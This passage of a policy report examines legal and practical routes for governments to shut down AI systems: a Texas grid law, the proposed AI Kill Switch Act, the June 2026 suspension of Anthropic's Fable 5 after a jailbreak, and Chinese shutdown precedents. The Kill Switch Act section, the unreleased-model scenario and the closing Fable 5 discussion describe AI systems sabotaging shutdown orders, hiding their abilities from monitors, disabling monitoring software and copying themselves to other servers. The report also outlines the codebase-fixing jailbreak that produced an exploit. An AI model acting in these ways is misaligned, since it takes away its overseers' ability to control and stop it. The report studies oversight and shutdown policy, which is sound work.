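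The Texas law therefore ensures that someone outside the company can cut the power to many new data centers. However, lawmakers wrote it for power shortages, and it doesn't authorize disconnecting a data center because of what its computers are doing. Sites that connected earlier don't need the equipment. A data center with enough backup generation could also keep running after the utility disconnected it, so officials would have to stop the generators too.

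### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced models. According to a news article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the order asked companies to volunteer for tests of their models' hacking abilities and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

If those tests reveal a serious danger, officials can ask the developer to delay the release, but the order doesn't let them require it. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute or a constitutional power to give orders to a private company, as the steel case established. The June order mainly helps the government notice problems, and only in models that a developer offers for testing.

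Companies may still feel pressure to comply with a voluntary request, because after June every developer knew that Commerce could send an "is informed" letter if it ignored one. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticizes this arrangement because the government has no trusted, standard process for assessing a model's risks and no proportionate remedies, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure.

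### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would create the first federal power designed for shutting down an AI system. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The secretary of homeland security would hold the power and act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

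Under the bill, a system counts as "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company counts as a "covered entity" if it operates such technology, makes it available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test would exclude a new laboratory with a highly capable model and no sales. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so it might be able to add companies that the first version missed.

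**What companies must be able to do.** Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the technology down.

The list does not mention stopping a training run. Its last item might cover that, but a company could argue that a system can't be shut down before it is finished. The department would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or returning customers to an earlier version.

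**What counts as an incident.** The bill lists four kinds of incident, and events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The first kind is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is loss of control, which means a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

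The definition of loss of control is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, since nobody intended that goal. The requirement that any order be proportionate would prevent the worst overreactions, but the department would still have a lot of discretion. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that current proposals don't make clear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified.

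**How an order would work.** A company has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is far too long in a fast-moving emergency, though nothing prevents the department from acting on information from elsewhere. Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that an incident "has occurred". Evidence that a model is likely to cause a disaster next week would therefore not be enough unless the model had already done something on the list. Hiding its abilities would count, so the department might not have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

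The company must then carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours. It also requires the department to check the company's confirmation through an audit, remote data or an inspection. Preserving the weights helps investigators, but the company could also use them to restart the model.

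**Appeals.** The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't bar the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, so a company that acted quickly might get a shutdown lifted within days. In China, courts are unlikely to suspend a measure that senior leaders support.

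**Penalties.** Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A leading developer could afford the larger fine for a while if it thought stopping would cost more, since Anthropic's first computing deal with SpaceX alone costs about $41 million a day. The department could also impose the fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. If a company refused to comply, a lawsuit by the attorney general would be the better remedy, because a judge can order compliance and punish people who disobey.

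Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to introduce it again, though conditions will be better because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post. Trump could still veto it. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

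### Does the bill reach internal models?

The most important gap concerns models that companies use only internally. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. A shutdown law that covered only released models would not apply to the systems that most worry their own developers.

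Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. That is the natural reading, but I think a government lawyer could challenge it.

 

The third-party test is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing. OpenAI would be a covered company because of ChatGPT. If one of its internal models also cost more than $100 million to develop, the department could argue that the model is covered technology belonging to a covered company. OpenAI could reply that, under the bill, a covered company must make "such technology" available, meaning the technology the order concerns. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

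The bill may also be hard to apply to an unfinished training run. It covers a system "developed" with $100 million of computing, and early in the run the developer may not yet have used that much. A government lawyer would have an easier case near the end, when computing costs had passed the threshold and the developer was already testing checkpoints.

The exclusion for testing may matter even more, because developers discover much of their models' worst behavior in tests. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation with an unreleased OpenAI model. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI might argue that the agents were still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The department's power to update definitions wouldn't settle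 this, because it covers the definitions of companies and technology but not of incidents.

### Other proposals

| Measure | What it would do about a dangerous model | Internal models and training | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident | Unclear | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Set rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Could help officials learn of problems | Introduced; revised text not yet published |
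| Anthropic's draft bill | Let the government block a model if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Unclear | Draft under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Covers development | Introduced in September; not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to build in a way for people to shut systems down | Unclear | The Senate blocked it in September |

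The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would mostly help with the early steps of a shutdown, because audits and incident reports could show officials that something was wrong. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The main dispute is over state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, while the version described in a summary Trahan released on November 19 would keep state laws that give people more protection.

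Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This would protect companies from a repeat of June, when Commerce acted on disputed evidence without a hearing, but it would also delay a stop by at least hours, and perhaps weeks. The standard would be hardest to meet for an unreleased model, because most of the evidence would be inside the company. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would let officials act on a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

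The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes a ban on superintelligent systems and on others with listed "precursor" traits, a pause in advanced development, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the act covers development, it would apply even to a training run that had no customers. A standing ban also removes the need to prove an emergency each time, but it would stop much work that may be harmless.

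States have been more successful at passing laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers dangers that arise before a model is released. It gives state officials no power to order a shutdown.

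### The unreleased-model case

Suppose a developer is training a model on rented chips in Texas and Indiana. An employee tells federal officials that the model has been disabling the software that monitors it, and the company's managers refuse to stop the training.

In December 2026, the officials would have no single order clearly suited to stopping the training run. Commerce could bar exports of the weights and keep foreign employees away from them, but the run could continue. The president could demand information under the Defense Production Act within a day or so, and could try to claim the chips for other work under Title I. A Title I order would probably lead the company to stop while it went to court, but it would rest on a power the government has barely used since the Korean War. Officials could use emergency economic powers only if there were a foreign threat, and the electricity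 laws only if there were a problem with the electricity.

If the model had broken into somebody else's computers, which is a federal crime, investigators could ask a judge for an ordinary search warrant and seize servers as evidence. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, but the warrant has to specify the place to search, which could be difficult when the run uses several suppliers. Its purpose would also be to collect evidence rather than to keep a model switched off.

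The Kill Switch Act would strengthen the government's position because it lists disabling a monitoring system as an incident. The department would still have to show that the behavior occurred outside structured testing, that the half-finished model was covered technology, and that an order to "shut down such technology" included training. The developer could dispute all of this in the D.C. Circuit, but it would face fines for every day it kept going, so it might well stop anyway.

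Lawmakers could remove much of the doubt with a short definition. California's legislature wrote one in 2024 in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers, before they started training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The definition explicitly included stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

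## A US order carried out: the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off public access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5, about four hours and 38 minutes after it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended. A customer was testing the model about once a minute when it went offline, so the time the shutdown took is known quite precisely, at least for that customer.

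The letter covered two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Officials acted because they believed users could jailbreak Fable 5, meaning get around its safeguards.

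### Timing the shutdown

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, published a log that shows when access ended. It came from a script that kept sending Fable 5 the word "hi". The 36th attempt got a reply at 9:57:59 pm, and the 37th failed at 9:59:00.

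| Time (Eastern) | Event | Time left until the failed request |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw the models | 8 hours 59 minutes |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | 7 hours 29 minutes |
| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| 8:50 pm | Claude's status page announces the suspension | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud division announces that it is revoking access | 33 minutes |
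| 9:58 pm | Willison's script gets its last answer | 1 minute |
| 9:59 pm | The next request fails | None |

The 90-minute figure, which comes from an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), was a deadline for withdrawing the models voluntarily, not the time the shutdown took. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) explains that Anthropic faced licensing restrictions if it missed the deadline. Anthropic missed it, and the letter followed nearly three hours later. The withdrawal took nine hours from the phone call, six times as long as officials had asked for.

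Willison's log covers only one account using Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Anthropic may have cut other customers off earlier or later. Axios also reported that users lost access by about 10 pm, so his timing was probably not unusual. But the script didn't test Mythos 5 or the copies of Fable 5 that cloud companies offered. The failed request returned an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. That proves Anthropic's servers had stopped accepting Willison's requests for Fable 5, but not that the model's chips were idle or that tasks it had already passed to other systems had ended.

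The log also shows that a company can confirm a shutdown before it is complete. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy of the status page, lists the message "We've suspended access" at 8:50 pm, but Willison was still getting answers more than an hour later. An official relying only on the status page would have recorded that the shutdown took three and a half hours instead of more than four and a half.

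Anthropic probably spent part of the evening working out what the letter required. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had imposed a license requirement without writing that the models must go offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the requirement would in practice take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. An explicit shutdown order might have saved some time. But the 1 pm call had given Anthropic more than four hours to prepare before the letter arrived, and a company might not get that much warning in a sudden emergency.

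### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license for "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person", including many of Anthropic's own employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, but it didn't forbid Americans to use the models.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone rather than trying to keep serving Americans.

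The worldwide shutdown thus depended on a gap in Anthropic's customer records. If the company had known every user's nationality, the same letter might have left Fable 5 running for tens of millions of Americans. That could happen next time, because the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since suggested, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that businesses work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their tools call a restricted model. A government that wants a model switched off for everyone would do better to order that directly, if a law allows it.

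### Cloud companies and other resellers

The government sent its letter only to Anthropic, but many customers reached Fable 5 through other companies. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) includes a copy of a notice in which Amazon's cloud division told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Amazon evidently controlled access on its own platform, so Anthropic needed its cooperation. Amazon had good reason to help, since its own warning had set off the government's response.

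GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for programmers, had launched Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant three days earlier. It suspended the model across all versions of Copilot on June 12 (GitHub, 2026). At 4:25 the next morning, the web-hosting company Netlify posted a notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). Netlify didn't have to do anything to enforce the order, because it only passed requests on to a model that was no longer available.

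So one letter was enough to remove the model from a chain of businesses, including some the officials may never have heard of. This worked because Anthropic had not given the resellers' customers the model's weights. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* (2026), an independent monitor, tested the model every five minutes through Anthropic's API and the reseller OpenRouter, and still found it offline later in June.

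### What kept running

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Four minutes after Willison's request failed, Claude's status history recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8 (IsDown, 2026). Users who had lost Fable 5 may have overloaded that model, although the same history lists several other problems with Opus models that week.

Anthropic kept the weights of the suspended models, since it could restore Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls. It almost certainly kept running Fable 5 internally. During the suspension, its engineers built a new safeguard for the model and government specialists tested it. Both tasks would have been hard to do without the model.

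Less is known about training. The letter covered exports and transfers of two finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop any training run. By the end of July, GitHub was recommending Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 as replacements for older models. Models take long enough to develop that work on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had probably begun before June 12 and continued through the suspension. Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally work with the restricted models for the first two weeks, which may have slowed some projects.

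### The warning and the talks before the letter

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5 and had told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to contact Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

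The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. One told Politico that the export controls were a "last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic's source said that the government had never indicated before the ultimatum that it saw a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the jailbreak and officials had not yet called it a national security threat.

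They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Four members of the House, including the Kill Switch Act's sponsor Ted Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask when officials had first raised their concerns and how long after that the order came. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

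In either account, about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the letter. That is fast for a decision involving the president and several departments, but several times as long as Anthropic took to comply.

### Was the bypass serious?

Rozenshtein reports that Sacks argued the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests before acting. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The report didn't describe what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

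Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few known, minor vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

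Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. The government has published no evidence for its view.

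Anthropic therefore has the better case about what Amazon's researchers extracted. But officials may have been worried about what a better jailbreak might extract later. One official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. If the underlying model is much more dangerous than its rivals, a small flaw in its safeguards could be worth taking seriously even when the first outputs it allows are harmless. However, Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities, so the concern was still about future jailbreaks.

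### Eighteen days of negotiation

By Sunday, June 14, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. At first the company wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem. But a US official said the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, judged its first changes inadequate. The White House's science and cyber offices and the Treasury also joined the technical talks.

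On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex to a second letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The clearance also covered foreign nationals working for those organizations and for Anthropic, according to Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

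Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by a developer at the Japanese company Classmethod, confirmed that day that the model was working on Amazon's cloud again. It had been unavailable for about eighteen and a half days, nearly a hundred times as long as Anthropic had taken to withdraw it.

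*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter set out what Anthropic had agreed to in return. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also published its own commitments, including earlier government access to powerful new models and a share of its computing for government tests.

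The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often, and some programmers soon complained that Fable 5 had become less useful.

The long suspension gives officials a reason to hesitate before ordering another. No existing rule set out what Anthropic had to prove to get its models back, or set a deadline for officials to decide. An official considering another order would have to expect weeks of disruption even if the danger turned out to be small.

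### The request about GPT-5.6

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on June 26, the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared, OpenAI said it would release a preview to government-approved partners and make the model more widely available in the coming weeks. The wider release came in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the process was not "optimal", but the company went along with it.

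OpenAI received a request rather than an export-control letter, so its case doesn't show how quickly a company stops after a legal order. The request was also easier to meet because GPT-5.6 had no public users yet. Still, the government delayed a leading developer's product for weeks without having to defend its legal authority. A person familiar with the June 12 order had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer defy the White House.

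### How far the timing carries over

A reasonable estimate for shutting down a public model is a few hours from a written order, if its developer controls the model and agrees to withdraw it. The developer could probably act faster if officials clearly explained the danger and explicitly asked for a shutdown. In a smaller case in the weeks before June 12, the government asked Anthropic to cut off one telecom company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said it did so quickly, without any threat of export controls.

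The June suspension was easier to carry out than a shutdown in many emergencies would be. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, and it had already argued publicly that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It was also preparing to go public, so a long fight with the administration would have been damaging. A developer that thought the order was illegal or politically motivated punishment might have gone to court first. No court had to rule on the letter's validity before it took effect, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after a third party sued.

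The order also covered only one product line. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 within minutes, and Anthropic kept most of its business. An order to withdraw every Claude model would have left hospitals, software companies and government offices with no other Anthropic model to switch to. That would have given Anthropic more reason to resist and officials more reason to delay.

Nobody was in physical danger on June 12, and the model did nothing to stay online. Anthropic's engineers did not have to search for hidden copies or wonder whether their own tools still worked. If a model had been copying itself to other companies' servers, four and a half hours would have been long enough for it to spread, and the error message that ended Willison's test would not have revealed those copies.

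The case offers the least guidance on unreleased models. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak because they could use Fable 5, and Willison could time its withdrawal for the same reason. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that unreleased models can also leak or be misused inside a company. She proposes assessing each developer's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Such assessments could give officials the kind of warning that Amazon supplied in June. Anthropic didn't have to stop a training run, so the case doesn't show how long that would take.

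## Chinese orders carried out: Bitcoin mining, exam periods and humanlike AI agents

In June 2021, officials in Sichuan gave the state power company two days to close 26 suspected Bitcoin mines. The order was part of a national crackdown on privately owned computing, and it is the nearest China has come to switching off AI data centers by force. In the other Chinese cases, chatbot companies turned off only particular features and kept their models running. They did this during college entrance exams and again before new rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026.

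### From a State Council meeting to the power switch

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The machines can't train an AI model, but a large mine looks much like a data center, with rows of chips that need cooling and a lot of electricity. China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining peaked at more than three-quarters in September 2019, according to Citi Newsroom. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that this share was already falling sharply before the crackdown.

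The crackdown began in May 2021, when a State Council meeting called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading. Provincial governments then turned this into orders. Xinjiang, the largest mining region, told power plants in the Zhundong industrial zone to close the mines there by June 9. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) reported that Xinjiang mines with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts had gone offline. OpenAI reported the same capacity for all its computing at the end of 2025.

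Sichuan, the second-largest region, followed on Friday, June 18. The South China Morning Post obtained and verified the notice, which divided the work among several bodies:

- The Sichuan branch of State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, had to close the 26 named companies by Sunday.
- The provincial branch of the NDRC would supervise, track electricity use and report every day.
- All electricity suppliers had to investigate their own customers, cut off any miners they found at once, and report the results by June 25.

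The 26 companies were in 15 counties, and local governments had to search for others. CoinDesk quotes an instruction to power companies to carry out the order "without any discount". The planners may have expected some power companies to be lenient with miners, who were good customers for Sichuan's hydropower in the rainy season.

State Grid could cut the power without the owners' help. Officials didn't need proof that the 26 companies were mining, and the notice called them only *potential* miners. That low standard made the order quick to carry out, but a company using many computers for something legal could have lost power by mistake.

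On the Friday, the provincial energy bureau told Caixin Global (2021) that it was still checking whether the documents circulating online were genuine. But the mines seem to have closed on time. By Monday, a former miner had told AFP that they had "closed everything" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

Two days is therefore a fair estimate of how long it took to stop mines that officials had already found. It excludes the earlier inspections that produced the list of 26 names and the roughly one month between the State Council statement and the Sichuan notice. A government would want a similar list in place before an AI emergency.

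According to The Block, some of the mines used hydropower that bypassed State Grid. That may be why the notice also covered every other power supplier. An order to State Grid alone would also miss the solar supply of the data-center park in Zhongwei.

### How much mining really stopped?

Hashrate is the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses at the puzzle every second. It fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, a week after Sichuan's deadline, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Citi Newsroom, also using Cambridge data, put the worldwide fall at 38 percent.

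Analysts can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly it solves its puzzles, so miners can't distort the estimate by hiding where their machines are. Such a large fall means that many machines actually stopped.

The figures for individual countries are less reliable. Cambridge gets them from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. The pools can see where a machine's internet connection appears to be, but a miner can disguise this with a virtual private network. The data put 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 percent in Ireland, although the Cambridge researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

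| Period | China's reported hashrate | China's reported share |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
| September 2021 | 30.47 EH/s | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | About 40 EH/s | 21.11% |

The January hashrate is calculated from China's share and the American figures for the same month. It suggests that Chinese mining grew by about 30 percent over four months while its share slipped, because the rest of the network grew faster. All of this growth was illegal. Forkast (2022) notes that the government had followed the June crackdown with a blanket ban in September, the month Chinese mining reappeared in the data.

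Nobody could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it's more likely that many miners had never stopped. Those miners probably routed their connections through other countries in July and August, then felt safe enough to use Chinese addresses again by September. If so, the reported zero overstated how completely the ban had worked. The researchers say underground miners mainly used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

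Many other miners moved abroad. Kazakhstan had 18 percent of the world's hashrate by August 2021, and the American hashrate rose from 43 EH/s that month to 71 EH/s in January 2022. By late December, the whole network's hashrate was almost back to its level before the ban. The ban could count as a success for officials who wanted mining out of Chinese cities, but it reduced Bitcoin mining worldwide for only about six months.

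A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a Bitcoin mine. Mining machines barely need to communicate, so an owner can spread them over dozens of sheds, each with its own small power supply. The GPUs in a training run need very fast connections, so they are normally housed at one big site or a few. Officials who could close 26 mines in a weekend could probably find a cluster of 50,000 GPUs and cut its power.

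Copies of a finished model are much more like the underground mines, since each needs only a few GPUs. Miners had to ship machines to Kazakhstan by the truckload, but a developer can send a model's weights abroad over the internet. No public figure like Bitcoin's hashrate would show how many copies were still running.

### Exam hours

China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place every June. More than 13 million students take it, and for many it decides whether and where they can go to university. Since at least 2025, the main Chinese chatbots have refused to answer questions from photos of test papers during exam hours.

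The 2025 gaokao ran from June 7 to 10. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended all photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao could still describe other pictures but refused test papers. *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that several platforms also restricted typed questions by blocking keywords such as the names of exam subjects, and that DeepSeek was the strictest.

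Reporters tested the restrictions outside a Shenzhen school on the first morning of the 2026 exam. At 8:30 am, before the first paper began, Doubao rejected a photo of a practice test and showed one reporter a message that the function would reopen after each paper ended. When the same photo was sent from another brand of phone, the only reply was that the picture was unacceptable. Once the exam was under way, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused to answer, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (2026).

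There is no published order behind any of this. In its 2026 admissions notice (教育部), the Ministry of Education tells provinces to clean up the online environment around the exam and block radio signals at test sites, but it gives no instructions to AI companies. On May 26, twelve days before the exam, a Chinese newspaper asked the companies what they planned to do. Doubao's customer service said it would suspend photo answers, though it had not yet received an official notice. Baidu had received no directive either. A representative of iFlytek had no concrete instructions but expected all the big models to have some limits, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

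Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that all the main platforms would restrict exam-related features from June 7 to 10. At a joint meeting on exam security in April, the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry had promised to crack down on high-tech cheating, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026).

The companies may have received a private instruction between May 26 and 29. Ding found that Yuanbao and Kimi, chatbots from different companies, explained their 2025 restrictions in the same words, which also suggests coordination. But the companies blocked different things, so any instruction probably left the details to them. They may instead have acted without an instruction because they knew what officials wanted, and no company would want its chatbot to be the one that helped a student cheat.

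On December 13, 2021, the education ministry used a formal order to have app stores temporarily remove apps that let students photograph their homework and search for the answers, as TMTPost's *China Temporarily Removes Homework Helper Apps for Students* reports. The apps could return once approved. The order came six months after a student in Hubei was caught using one of them during the gaokao. Two of the apps had already dropped their search feature in August, Lee (2021) notes.

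The exam limits show that Chinese developers can turn off a function nationwide at a set hour and restore it the same day. That would be useful in an emergency involving a public model. But the companies had months to prepare because the exam date is known in advance, and they blocked only one kind of request. Doubao kept answering ordinary questions throughout. Students with an open-weight model on a laptop at home could have used it as usual.

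### The rules on humanlike AI

The CAC published draft rules on humanlike AI services on December 27, 2025, and invited comments until January 25, according to the text republished by Huanqiu. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on April 10, 2026, to take effect on July 15 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Companies therefore had 96 days to comply from the release of the final rules and 200 days from the first draft.

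The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but don't require providers to close them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction, and give extra protection to children and elderly users.

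Several big platforms closed the features anyway. Tencent removed custom characters from Yuanbao in June. On Friday, July 3, Doubao told users that its custom agents would go offline on July 15, and Qwen made a similar announcement the next day. Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-made agents on July 10 and its other agent functions by July 15, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. Qwen's users had six days' notice of the first shutdown, although the company had expected the change for months.

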